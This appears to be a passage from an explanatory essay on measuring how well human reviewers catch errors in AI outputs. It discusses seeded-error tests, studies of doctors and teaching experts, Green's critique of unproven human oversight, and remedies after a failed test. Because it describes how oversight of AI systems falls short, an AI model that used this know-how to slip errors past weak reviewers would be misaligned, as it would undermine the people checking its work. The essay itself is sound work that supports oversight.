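In a simulation described in epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. Between 13 and 15 of them missed each error, yet 75% considered the drafts safe. Asking reviewers whether they trust a system is clearly no substitute for testing whether they catch its errors. But the catch rate of about one in three is based on only four errors, and the doctors may have been less careful because no real patient was waiting. However, 22% of the drafts were faulty, and reviewers who see far fewer errors may miss more of them.

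The second test, in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), used an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve experts scored 12 videos for ten qualities on a five-point scale, then saw the AI's scores and could revise their own. The researchers had altered 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors. They later discarded eight of the altered scores because an expert couldn't fairly have been expected to recognise them as wrong.

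The experts disagreed with 44% of the remaining planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They noticed 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. If the clerks rejected wrong and correct instructions at the same rates as the experts, and 2% of instructions were wrong, they would stop about 18 wrong instructions and 196 correct ones each week, so only one rejection in 12 would be justified.

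When the AI's score was a planted error, the experts revised their own score 21% of the time. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that people can recognise a bad output without acting on it. But the experts had already scored the video themselves, so they could reject the AI's score by leaving their own unchanged. A clerk who notices a fault on a payment screen, by contrast, has to press "hold" or "reject" to stop the payment. A test with planted errors should therefore count whether she stopped the payment, not whether she later says that it looked odd.

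### Other signs to watch

Between tests, a firm can look for changes in its ordinary records:

| Sign | What it may reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Approvals too fast for anyone to have opened the order | A clerk may leave the screen open while she does something else |
| Reasons given | Whether clerks refer to specific records | People may pick the first reason on a list |
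| Outcomes of escalated cases | How many objections were justified | Wrong instructions that nobody questioned never appear |
| Differences between shifts | Tiredness, understaffing or a different attitude among colleagues | The night shift may get different work, or every shift may be equally poor |
| Errors found later | Real mistakes that reviewers missed | Many mistakes surface after months or never |

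Errors found later are the best of these signs because they are real, but their count can rise just because people are looking harder. The firm could instead have a second person re-examine a random sample of approved instructions. At a 60% catch rate, about 16 of the 1,878 instructions approved each week are wrong. If that person examines 200 and also catches 60% of errors, they will find about one in 20 hours. Reviewing 50 seeded errors takes five hours and gives a much better estimate of the catch rate, but the random sample can reveal kinds of mistake that the auditor didn't think to plant.

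### Green's case against unproven oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which has not been shown. Police officers in London judged face recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing, and their overrides tended to be harsher on Black defendants. Green accepts that call screeners in Allegheny County avoided many of their algorithm's errors, but considers such results unusual.

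Green also argues that requiring human oversight makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts the blame to its operators. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green says an agency should improve an algorithm or stop using it if nobody would trust it without frequent overrides.

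Under his proposal, an agency would have to show, before adopting the system, that people can oversee it. Developers would test it first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use it. The agency would publish its justification, obtain democratic approval and continue to monitor how people use the system.

A weak check can be much better than none. Even the firm's tired reviewers, who catch only 30% of errors, prevent 12 mistakes a week, which is worthwhile if the mistakes are serious enough. In a study cited by *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But errors were very common in those notes, which probably made the reviewers more alert than someone who sees one error in 50.

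Another reply is that only a test in real use can prove that a check works. In a laboratory, people know they are being studied, errors are usually more common, and nobody has a queue of 300 requests. A ban on using a system until there is conclusive proof could therefore last forever. It would also leave in place the existing human process, which many organisations have never tested either.

Green's proposal partly answers this, since it includes monitoring after adoption. A firm can also gather evidence in stages, starting with a simulation, then letting the agent handle small payments the firm could afford to lose, and raising the limit only when seeded tests justify it. Meanwhile, the check may be useful, but managers shouldn't treat it as a reason to take more risk. If they assume it catches 95% of errors and it catches only 60%, 16 mistakes a week will get through when they expected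 two.

Green's most basic objection is that some systems would be unjust even if reviewers corrected every error, because their purpose is wrong. A seeded test can't resolve this objection, because a high catch rate doesn't make it right to use software to punish staff for joining a union.

### After a failed test

The firm should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. Suppose a wrong payment typically costs £1,000. At typical costs, the check pays for itself if it catches more than about 40% of errors, so a result of 46% to 72% is a pass. But if the directors want to lose no more than £10,000 a week to missed errors, the check has to catch at least 75%, and the same result is a failure. The check is still worth keeping in that case, but the firm needs another safeguard to meet the directors' limit.

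Retraining makes sense when a few reviewers lack specific knowledge that their colleagues have, such as how a credit note works. The firm should then test them again with new errors. If someone keeps missing errors that others catch, and has seen enough of them to rule out bad luck, a different job may help more than another course.

If nearly everybody misses the same error, the task is probably at fault. Each error in the AI-drafted messages was missed by most of the doctors, so retraining the weakest few would have achieved little. The firm should redesign the check so that the clerks see the record that would expose the error.

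Reducing the number of requests each clerk checks is the right response when clerks can find the errors but don't have time. The firm can test whether time is the problem by giving some clerks half the usual number of requests for several weeks, with the same kinds of seeded error. If their catch rate rises sharply, the firm should slow the agent down, hire more reviewers or stop checking the least risky payments.

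The firm should withdraw the AI system if reviewers with enough time and complete records still miss too many errors, or if the system costs more than it saves. At a 60% catch rate, the 16 missed errors cost £16,000 a week, and checking and needless rejections cost another £15,920. The purchasing agent is therefore worth keeping only if it saves more than about £32,000 a week compared with doing the work by hand, after allowing for the mistakes people would make. Where a missed error could injure someone, the organisation should suspend the system while it tries the other remedies. Withdrawing part of the system may be enough. If the clerks miss too many errors only on payments to new suppliers, people can take over those payments while the agent continues with the routine ones.
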